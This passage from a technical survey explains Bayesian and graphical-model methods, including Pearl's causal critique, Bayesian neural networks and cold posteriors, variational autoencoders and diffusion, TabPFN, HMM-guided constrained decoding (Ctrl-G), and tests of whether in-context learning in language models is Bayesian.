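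A user can put the third word in the prompt and ask for the second, and the model will usually suggest something sensible. But this is a new prediction, and it may not match the 40% implied by the model's own probabilities. In one of Van den Broeck's examples, a small model from 2025 had to write a sentence containing "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order, but instead wrote that the dog caught the frisbee. Stronger models can draft a sentence, check it and try again, which makes such errors less common, but the exact calculation is still just as hard. Van den Broeck's group works around the problem by pairing the language model with a hidden Markov model that estimates what is likely to come later.

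### Pearl's objection

Pearl has criticised these methods for a different reason, describing them as "just fitting a curve to data" in a remark that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. Pearl distinguishes between questions about what an observation implies, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. A model that perfectly fits observed data can answer the first kind and still get the other two wrong.

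In the burglar alarm example from the beginning, a burglary has a probability of 1%, which rises to 31% when the alarm sounds. If the owner sets off the alarm by pressing its test button, the probability of a burglary shouldn't change. In a Bayesian network with an arrow from burglary to alarm, deleting the arrows that lead into the alarm represents this intervention and keeps the probability at 1%.

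But a network with the arrow reversed, from alarm to burglary, can fit the same four weights exactly. It has no arrow into the alarm to delete, so it wrongly gives a 31% chance of a burglary after the owner presses the button. We can't tell which network is right by passively observing alarms and burglaries, however many nights of data we collect. We need an experiment, or prior knowledge that alarms don't cause burglaries. An autoregressive model's arrows can't supply that knowledge because they follow the order of the words, and a sentence like "The alarm sounded because of a burglary" puts the effect before the cause.

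The main reply is that text, unlike a log of alarms and burglaries, includes descriptions of experiments, explanations of what causes what, and warnings not to confuse correlation with causation. A model that predicts text well has to learn what people typically write after "I pressed the test button". In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, Pearl largely accepted this point, saying that language models learn from authors who already have causal models of the world. The argument about curve fitting still applies to a model trained only on passive measurements, but it doesn't show what a model trained on text can or can't do.

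Early tests of causal reasoning in language models gave mixed results. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. It was right 97% of the time, 13 points better than the best earlier method, which looked for patterns in measurements. GPT-4 received only the names of the quantities, so it may have been repeating facts from its training data. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested seventeen language models on questions that used letters such as A and B instead of familiar names. Each question listed which variables were correlated and asked what followed about causes. The models did little better than chance.

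*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) repeated Jin's test with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model scored 33 on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing gets about 20. It scored 48 when it had to write out the relationships as a graph first. The improvement is clear, but 48 is still a poor score, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

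The objection is also weaker for systems that can act. A program that runs code, changes one line and runs it again is carrying out an experiment, so it is no longer limited to passive observation. It still has to choose useful experiments and interpret the results correctly, and predicting text well doesn't guarantee that it can do either.

### Where graphical models still do the work

A robot mapping a building has to work out the layout and its own position at the same time. Engineers commonly use a factor graph, which has one kind of node for unknown quantities and another for the measurements that connect them. A wheel sensor connects two successive positions, and a camera connects a position with a landmark. Suppose the wheel sensor measures 10 metres down a corridor and 9 metres back, but the camera shows that the robot has returned exactly to its starting point. If the two wheel measurements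 are equally reliable, the most probable distance is 9.5 metres each way. Each measurement involves only a few unknowns, so a program can solve for thousands of positions quickly. GTSAM, a software library that began at Georgia Tech, does this for many robots. A neural network may recognise the landmarks, while the factor graph combines the measurements.

Phones on 5G networks and recent versions of Wi-Fi use error-correcting codes called low-density parity-check codes for data. The transmitter adds extra bits so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. The receiver assigns each bit a probability of being 1 and runs a version of Pearl's belief propagation to recover the message. Suppose a group has three bits, and the received signal gives a 90% chance that the first is 1 and a 90% chance that the second is 0. The third must be 1 if both of these guesses are right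 or both are wrong, so its probability of being 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Real codes have many overlapping groups, so the graph connecting bits to groups has loops and the method is only approximate, but it works very well. It may account for more calculations than any other kind of probabilistic inference in the world.

A child's genes depend on the grandparents' only through the parents, so a family tree is already a Bayesian network. Programs for calculating inherited risk have relied on this since the 1970s. Geneticists also use hidden Markov models to fill in parts of a genome that a cheap test didn't read. Programs such as Beagle treat each chromosome as a series of stretches from other people's chromosomes, and the hidden state is the person each stretch comes from.

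Epidemiologists who can't run an experiment draw a graph of what might cause what, then use it to decide which factors to adjust for. The graph can also show that adjusting for a factor would bias the result. If two unrelated diseases each put people in hospital, a study of hospital patients will find a misleading negative link between them, for the same reason that learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely when an alarm has gone off. A 2021 review by Peter Tennant and colleagues found 234 health studies that reported using such graphs, 62% of which made at least one graph available. These graphs often have no probability tables, because researchers estimate the numbers separately with ordinary statistical methods.

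In the first three fields, people know the missing arrows are right, or nearly right, before they see any data. Engineers designed the parity checks, and the laws of inheritance rule out a direct path from grandparent to grandchild. Nobody had comparable knowledge about which words in a sentence depend on which. Epidemiologists are often unsure of their arrows too, but they need answers about interventions, and drawing the graph lets other researchers see and challenge the assumptions.

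## Bayesian methods inside and around neural networks, 1992 to 2026

In 2016 it still seemed possible that neural networks and graphical models would be used together. In *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wang and Yeung (2016) proposed using neural networks for perception, such as recognising what is in an image, and passing the results to a graphical model for higher-level inference. They considered graphical models "still more powerful and flexible" for inference. Speech recognition and image segmentation were already moving away from this division. But researchers also found ways to use probability without having an expert draw a graph, and some of these have done well.

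### Averaging over the weights

Ordinary training produces one setting of a neural network's weights. Many other settings may fit the data almost as well but give different predictions for a new case. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all the settings, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Suppose only three settings of a network's weights are possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They predict a 90%, 20% and 30% chance, respectively, that a patient's mole is malignant. Ordinary training would keep only the most probable setting, giving a prediction of 90%. The Bayesian average is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 50%, which better reflects the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

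Real weights vary continuously, so the average becomes an integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Here D is the training data, x is the new case, y is the answer and w is the full set of weights. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior p(w | D) is proportional to the likelihood p(D | w) times the prior p(w).

For a straight-line model with bell-curve noise, this integral has a simple formula. No formula is known for a neural network, which passes its weights through many layers of curved functions. Summing over the possible settings is also infeasible, since trying only two values for each of a million weights would mean 2^1,000,000 settings. Variable elimination doesn't help, because the data make the weights depend on one another. If one weight is too high, another can compensate, just as an earthquake can account for an alarm in place of a burglary.

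Researchers therefore approximate the posterior distribution over the weights. In 1992 David MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which finds the best setting of the weights and fits a bell curve around it. The curve is wide in directions where changing the weights does little harm, but it misses any good settings elsewhere. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions, often with a separate bell curve for each weight, for the one closest to the posterior. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Many researchers regard this as an alternative to Bayesian inference rather than a form of it.

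Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to neural networks in the 1990s. The method is slower but approaches the exact answer if it runs for long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where probable settings are low ground, and it moves the particle in long slides instead of making small random changes. After each slide, the program accepts or rejects the new position. Every small step of a slide requires a pass through all the training data.

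### The 60-million-pass experiment

For 25 years nobody knew how well the fast approximations matched the true posterior of a realistic network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's specialised chips to find out. Their main test used 40,960 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Each sample from the posterior took 70,248 steps, and they kept 720 samples. The run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, where a few hundred passes are usually enough.

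The average over these samples was more accurate than a single ordinary network or an ensemble of 50, and it gave higher probabilities to the right answers. Both results also held for a set of photographs with 100 classes and for film reviews classified as positive or negative.

The Bayesian average was less impressive at recognising unfamiliar inputs. When the team mixed in photographs of house numbers, which were not in the network's training data, the Bayesian average assigned higher confidence to a familiar picture than to an unfamiliar one 88% of the time. The figure was 85% for the ensemble and 99% for a method designed for this task.

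On blurred or noisy versions of the photographs, the Bayesian average did worst of all the methods tested. When the damage was severe, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. Later the same year, Izmailov and other colleagues explained that the inference was correct but the prior was a bad one for damaged pictures. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training picture. Its weight then has no effect on the training predictions, so the data don't constrain it and its posterior is as wide as its prior. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes this one to zero. When noise brightens the pixel, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but each Bayesian sample multiplies the pixel's value by a random weight, which changes the prediction.

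In the same study, deep ensembles gave predictions closer to those of the long run than standard variational inference did, even though variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior and ensembles are not. This was encouraging for researchers without 512 chips, who could still train ensembles.

### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Florian Wenzel and colleagues had published an awkward result in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). Their Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single ordinary network, but improved markedly when they sharpened the posterior:

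p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T), with T less than 1.

With T = 1/2, a setting that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. T corresponds to temperature in physics, so researchers call the sharpened version a cold posterior. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the ordinary posterior, with T = 1, gives the best predictions on average. An improvement from cooling therefore suggests that the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

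Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code and found that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped or shifted copies of each picture. A flipped picture of a cat provides some extra evidence about cats, but the usual formula doesn't count it. This makes the posterior too wide, and cooling compensates by narrowing it. On film reviews, without augmentation, T = 1 did best of the temperatures they tried.

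That wasn't the only cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title alone. Curation matters because people who build data sets often drop pictures that labellers disagree about, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. Yijie Zhang and colleagues then proved, in work collected in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), that cooling helps only if the plain posterior underfits, meaning it follows the training data too loosely. None of this contradicts Bayes' theorem, but someone using a Bayesian neural network has to get the assumptions right, and specialists took several years to work out which ones were wrong for a standard set of photographs.

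The prior may be at fault, because nobody can interpret an individual weight. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason people can't design informative priors for networks. PATHFINDER's expert could estimate how often a disease produces a given feature, but would have no basis for estimating a single weight in a network. In practice, the choice of prior may matter less. Izmailov and colleagues tried three shapes of prior on the film reviews, and accuracy was 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. They concluded that a network's architecture does more than the prior on its weights to determine what it can learn.

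### Bayesian weights in language models

In 2024 Yuesong Shen and colleagues used a variational method to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from scratch. The method matched ordinary training with nearly the same amount of computation and gave better estimates of the model's uncertainty. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and most work on larger models has applied Bayesian methods to only a small part of each model.

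That part is usually an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train to specialise a model without changing the rest. A model adapted on a few thousand examples tends to be far too confident. In 2023 Adam Yang and colleagues applied MacKay's Laplace approximation to the adapter of a Llama 2 model, which brought its confidence much closer to its accuracy. In 2025 Haizhou Shi and colleagues reported a method that doesn't need this approximation. It takes a finished adapter and adds as much random variation to its weights as it can without spoiling the model's performance on a small set of examples. Averaging over several random versions then gives better uncertainty estimates, but requires running the model several times for each answer.

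These methods improve a model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. They also treat most of the model's knowledge as certain, because they keep the billions of weights outside the adapter fixed.

### Hidden variables and the variational bound

Inferring a probability distribution over a few hidden variables is much easier than inferring one over every weight in a network. In 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, in which a hidden list of perhaps 50 numbers, z, describes an image, x. A neural network called the decoder gives p(x | z), the probability of the image given the list. As a graphical model, the variational autoencoder has one arrow, from z to x, and the decoder replaces the probability table.

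Training by maximum likelihood needs p(x), which is an integral over every possible z and again has no formula. Kingma and Welling maximised a lower bound instead. Take any distribution q(z) and multiply and divide by it:

log p(x) = log ∫ q(z) × [p(x | z) p(z) / q(z)] dz.

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average, with q supplying the weights. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Therefore

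log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

E_q means the average under q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The bound is high when hidden values drawn from q reproduce the image well and q is close to the prior. The bound is lower than log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)), so the two are equal when q is the posterior.

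The speaker from the hidden Markov model can illustrate the bound. The first sound is equally likely to be a vowel or a consonant. A vowel is loud with probability 0.9 and a consonant with probability 0.2, so the probability of a loud sound is 0.55. If q also gives vowel and consonant a probability of one half each, the bound is ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.2 = −0.857, which shows only that the probability of a loud sound is at least 0.42. If q gives the vowel its posterior probability, 0.818, the bound rises to the exact log probability, log 0.55.

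Searching separately for the best q for every image would be slow, so a second network, the encoder, takes an image and outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for q. This is an example of amortized inference, in which training takes a lot of computation but the trained network can then produce an approximate posterior for new data in a single pass. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the bound.

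Diffusion models, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in 2015, use the same bound with a fixed encoder. The encoder adds a little random noise to an image, perhaps 1,000 times, until nothing of the image remains. The noisy versions are the hidden variables, and the network learns to reverse each step. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise and works back. Each version depends directly only on the slightly noisier one before it, so a diffusion model is a Bayesian network in the shape of a chain, with a whole image at each node.

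In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that training on this bound amounts to predicting the noise in each picture, with some steps counting more than others. They got their best pictures by departing from the probability theory behind the method and counting all the steps equally. This reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures from 13.5 to 3.2, but made the bound slightly worse, raising it from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value (lower is better, and an uncompressed value takes 8). In 2021 a team including Kingma aimed for likelihood instead and reached 2.65 bits on the same kind of photographs, compared with 2.80 for a strong autoregressive model.

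Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator from 2022, uses a variational autoencoder to shrink the image and a diffusion model to work on the smaller version. Its developers gave the autoencoder's KL term a weight of about one millionth, so the autoencoder acts mostly as a compressor. Millions of people have used this system, which descends from variational inference but doesn't give them a posterior for anything. Van den Broeck classes both kinds of model as expressive but far from tractable. They generate images well, but computing the exact probability of one half of an image given the other half is infeasible.

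### Learning to predict from a prior

A network can also learn Bayesian prediction from examples. This requires only a program that generates random problems, and no one has to compute a posterior.

Suppose half of all coins are fair and half land heads 80% of the time. A program picks a coin at random and tosses it four times, and a network has to predict the fourth toss from the first three. Out of a million rounds, about 318,500 begin with three heads, 62,500 from fair coins and 256,000 from biased ones. The fourth toss is also heads in 236,050 of these, or 74.1%, which is the probability Bayes' theorem gives. A network that learns to predict the fourth toss as well as possible must therefore output this figure after three heads, although nobody has told it that there are two kinds of coin.

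The general argument is short. Let P be the correct Bayesian prediction for some given data, and M the network's. If training scores the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, its average loss is

−Σ P(y) log M(y) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ M).

H(P) depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, so the network can't reduce it. The KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when M equals P. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives this result, following Wakayama and Suzuki, for tasks that come from a prior. It holds for an ideal network with unlimited training. A real transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, may fall short. For example, its prediction can change with the order of the examples, even when that order carries no information.

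Astronomers have used the same idea since 2021 to analyse gravitational waves. They simulate many black-hole collisions with parameters drawn from a prior, then train a network to infer the masses and positions from the signals. This cut the analysis time for each event from about a day to under a minute.

### TabPFN

TabPFN, from a group in Freiburg, applies this method to spreadsheets. Given a table of past patients that records who recovered, it predicts whether new patients will recover. For about 20 years the best tools for such jobs had been gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Gradient-boosted trees have to be trained from scratch on each table, and getting the best results means trying many settings.

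Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a transformer on about 100 million artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random directed graph without cycles, assigns each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network or decision tree, and passes noise through the graph from the top down. Some nodes become the table's columns, and one becomes the column to predict. The prior is therefore a distribution over causal graphical models of the kind Pearl championed, although no expert draws them and the trained transformer does not contain any.

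Training took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics cards. The trained network reads a real table and predicts the missing entries in one pass, without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, and the predictions approximate Bayesian predictions under the prior that generated the artificial tables.

The team tested TabPFN on 57 real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the 29 that involved choosing a category, it took an average of 2.8 seconds and beat every standard method, even when each had been tuned for four hours. With default settings it scored 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees. The scale runs from the worst method on each table to the best, which makes gaps look larger than they are. TabPFN also ran on a graphics card while the other methods ran on ordinary processors, though the team says a graphics card wouldn't have helped them.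 TabPFN was slower at prediction, taking 0.2 seconds for a single prediction from a table of 10,000 rows, about 1,000 times as long as CatBoost.

Later versions accept much larger tables. These are the limits given by Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the company that now develops it:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (tested above) | 10,000 | 500 |
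| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists lower limits for two of them, 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5 and 200 columns for TabPFN-3.

TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Its most accurate version beat the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons. But most TabArena tables are fairly small. The test rows are also chosen at random from the same source as the training rows, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a hospital's prediction tool would work on next year's patients, or on patients at a hospital that supplied no data.

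*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 142 tables to cover such cases. Models like TabPFN did best on small tables, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks still did better on large tables and on groups absent from the training data. Prior Labs, which took part in the study, then adjusted TabPFN's prior to generate more tables with unfamiliar groups. TabPFN-3.5 now leads the benchmark overall, though carefully tuned conventional networks still do better on the largest tables and at predicting later or unfamiliar cases.

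Results from medicine are more mixed than the company's. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. XGBoost scored higher on two large intensive-care databases, 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759. TabPFN-3 scored higher on small diabetes and heart disease datasets, but by less than the margin of error. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reached the conclusion in its title.

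For small tables, then, an approximately Bayesian method is at least as good as the long-standing favourite and much easier to use. Chemists are among its users. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied it to explosives and similar compounds, and found that predictions took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost. The prior's role has changed, however. PATHFINDER's probabilities recorded an expert's beliefs about lymph nodes, whereas Prior Labs chooses a prior because networks trained on it predict well, and revises it when a benchmark reveals a weakness.

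### A hidden Markov model beside a language model

Conditioning on later words is hard for a language model, as the sentence about spilled milk showed. Suppose a user wants text that satisfies some condition α, such as containing the phrase "gets cold". By Bayes' theorem, the right probability for the next token is

p(next | α, text so far) ∝ p(next | text so far) × p(α | next, text so far).

The language model supplies the first factor on the right. The second factor is the probability that the finished text will satisfy α, and computing it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation.

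In one of Van den Broeck's examples, the text so far is "It's a pain" and α is the condition that the finished text must not be offensive. The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" 0.1. The chance that the finished text will meet the condition is 0.1 with "in" and 0.8 with "to". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the better choice.

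*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difficult factor with a hidden Markov model. Its system, Ctrl-G, trains the hidden Markov model on millions of texts generated by the language model. The hidden Markov model has 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters, and it needs no further training when the condition changes.

The user's condition becomes a small state machine that reads one token at a time. For "gets cold", it has three states: no match is in progress, the last token was "gets", or the whole phrase has appeared. Six transitions connect these states, and a text passes if the machine ends in the last one.

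Ctrl-G then works backwards from the end of the text. Let A(z, s) be the probability of eventually passing when the hidden state is z and the machine is in state s. At the last token, A is 1 if s is the passing state and 0 otherwise. One token earlier, it is

A(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) × Σ_s′ A′(z′, s′) × p(a token that moves s to s′ | z′),

where A′ is the value already computed for the following token. This is variable elimination along a chain. For n tokens, a machine with m arrows and h hidden states, the work grows as O(nmh²). With 30 tokens and the six arrows for "gets cold", that is about 190 billion small steps, which is manageable on a graphics processor.

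The hidden Markov model is only a rough copy of the language model, which can make the prose clumsy, but the output is still guaranteed to satisfy the condition, such as including a required phrase. If a token would make the condition impossible to satisfy, the hidden Markov model gives it a probability of exactly zero, so the product is zero too.

Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G, applied to a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 on 800 short writing tasks. Each task required certain phrases, a certain length, or both. People rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements.

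| Task and system | Met the requirements | Quality | Met them and rated above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story, GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 56% |
| Continue a story, Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 92% |
| Fill a gap, GPT-4 | 36% | 3.44 | 24% |
| Fill a gap, Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.67 | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often ignored the instructions. Filling a gap was harder for it because the new text has to lead into what follows. Today's models follow instructions far better, so the difference would be smaller now, but they still aren't guaranteed to follow them.

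The comparison between Ctrl-G and purely logical control is more lasting. Some tools only block tokens that would make the condition impossible to meet. When asked for a sentence ending "in the park", one such tool produced a sentence about a suspect and then added "in the park". Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Both sentences meet the condition, but the logical tool has no way to prefer words that make the required ending natural.

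Ctrl-G helped less with arithmetic. The 7-billion-parameter model had left out at least one of the numbers in 293 of 1,319 school problems. When Ctrl-G required it to mention every number, accuracy on those problems rose from about 25% to 28%. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses the same kind of hidden Markov model as Ctrl-G, but during training, to steer a language model towards chosen patterns of reasoning.

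Hidden Markov models belong to a larger family called probabilistic circuits, which compute probabilities using only sums and products. A simple one is

p(a, b) = 0.6 × p₁(a) × p₁(b) + 0.4 × p₂(a) × p₂(b).

To find p(a) alone, a program replaces p₁(b) and p₂(b) with 1, since the probabilities of all values of b add up to 1. The same method works in a circuit with billions of parameters, as long as each product multiplies terms that share no variables and each sum adds terms that cover the same variables. In 2025 Oliver Broadrick, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that circuits are less restrictive than they look. Roughly, if any fast algorithm can compute such partial probabilities for a family of distributions, then the family also has circuits of reasonable size. The theorem doesn't show how to learn a good circuit from data, and Ctrl-G still uses a transformer to generate the text.

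### Does large-scale AI need Bayesian deep learning?

*Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, by Papamarkou, Skoularidou and 23 colleagues (2024), argues that deep learning research concentrates on accuracy with large sets of images and text, and neglects uncertainty, scientific data, and systems that keep learning or choose which data to collect. A chemist with money for only ten more experiments, for example, needs to know where a model is unsure. Bayesian optimisation, a related method with a good record, fits a small probabilistic model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next one. DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo this way in 2016 and raised one version's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 66.5%.

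Yet developers have built the leading language models without a posterior over their weights, as far as their public descriptions show. Supporters of Bayesian deep learning know this, and many of them met at the German research centre Dagstuhl in November 2024 for a seminar called *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, announced a follow-up in October 2025 and complained that large systems often can't estimate their own uncertainty reliably.

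That complaint is fair, but a posterior over the weights isn't necessarily the cure. In the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, the nearest thing to an exact posterior improved ordinary predictions but worsened predictions on damaged images. One faster remedy is to measure how often a model is right when it reports 90% confidence, then rescale its confidence to match, which takes minutes. This doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs, where reliable uncertainty estimates matter most, but the Bayesian networks weren't dependable there either.

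Something like Bayes' theorem does appear in the training of many chat models, although it applies to answers and not to weights. Developers reward good answers while penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point. As Fan shows, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The original model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If β is 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7. Practical training methods only approximate this, and most developers who use them don't need to think of it as Bayesian.

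Limited computing power probably explains most of developers' choices of method. With ten times as much, they could average over ten networks or train one larger network on more data, and for language models they have nearly always chosen the larger network. A hospital with records of 200 patients can't buy more data on a rare disease, so it has more to gain from averaging over the explanations that fit its records. TabPFN makes this averaging computationally practical, though the free version's licence forbids commercial use.

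## Whether language models carry out Bayesian inference, 2021 to 2026

TabPFN makes approximately Bayesian predictions because its developers trained it on problems generated from a prior. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, only to predict the next token of ordinary text, yet GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. One possible explanation is that learning to predict text well also teaches a network to do Bayesian inference.

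### In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest why. Each document in the training text has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and a model can continue the document well only if it infers the concept from the part it has read. In a prompt, the hidden concept is the task:

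p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The second factor is the posterior probability of each concept given the prompt. With coins we can work it out exactly. Suppose there are only two concepts, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. The prompt is a list of tosses.

| Tosses so far | Posterior for the 80% coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
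|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.941 | 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765 |
| one of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Real prompts are harder because they don't look like the training text. A biography usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, while the prompt above jumps from "German" to another name. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives enough information about the concept to outweigh the misleading effect of these jumps. The proof assumes that every document comes from a hidden Markov model determined by its concept, that the task is one of the concepts in the training text, and that the model has learned the distribution of documents perfectly. It therefore doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language,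 as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more examples and longer ones. They failed when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompt came from a concept absent from that text. The second failure supports the theory, because no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. However, one network's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points with the order of the same four examples.

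### The martingale test

The order of coin tosses carries no information about the coin. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, for sequences of any length, then its predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden bias. So one can test whether a model's predictions of coin tosses are Bayesian, without knowing its prior, by checking whether it gives reorderings the same probability.

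Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. If Z₁ to Zₙ are the tosses so far, then for every k

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ).

In words, given the tosses seen so far, the next toss and any later one should have the same probability of heads. After one head, the Bayesian in the table gives the second toss a 0.68 chance of heads. For the third toss, we average over the possible results of the second. The second is heads with probability 0.68, which would raise the prediction to 0.765, and tails with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.5. The average, 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, is again 0.68. A predictor that overreacted to streaks and gave 0.85 after two heads would average 0.738 for the third toss, which is higher than its 0.68 for the second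 even though it has no new evidence.

This could matter in practice. Falck and colleagues describe a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to simulate the other 50. If the model fails the test, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last, even though the order should be irrelevant.

Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 tosses of a simulated coin and had them generate more. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with simulated patients described in words. The older GPT-3 did better on the coins than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers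 suspect that training chat models to follow instructions may have made them worse at this.

A model that departs from Bayesian behaviour on 1% of tosses has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100, so Falck and colleagues mostly used short runs. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but failing their test shows only that a model's distribution treats early and late tosses differently. The model still obeys the laws of probability, because the next-token probabilities of an autoregressive model always multiply to a consistent joint distribution. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was wearing down would also treat early and late tosses differently, and so would fail the test.

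Passing the test is also informative. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that any predictor with the martingale property behaves as if it had a posterior over some hidden quantity, even if no such quantity was specified in its training.

### How much the order of examples costs

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic loss to measure how much worse a model's predictions are than a Bayesian's, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure. A predictor that gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, so it loses 1 bit if p was 50% and 0.32 bits if p was 80%.

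Suppose a model predicts a coin toss after one head and one tail. It gives heads a 60% chance if the head came first and a 40% chance if the tail came first. The Bayesian answer is 50% in either order, which is also the average of the model's two predictions. But each prediction has an expected log loss 0.029 bits higher than the Bayesian answer's. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using a single order, averaged over the orders, always equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative penalty for not averaging.

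They then measured the extra loss for two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They mixed a 1% share of even odds into the models' predictions to rule out infinite losses. After 256 tosses, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 0.020 bits more per toss than the Bayesian, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011 bits more. They also checked whether a simpler predictor, such as one that just repeats the frequency of heads so far, would explain the results equally well. After four tosses, the smaller model's averaged predictions were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian's and 0.145 bits from the frequency predictor's. By 256 tosses, all three nearly agree, so results from long sequences can't show which predictor the model matches better.

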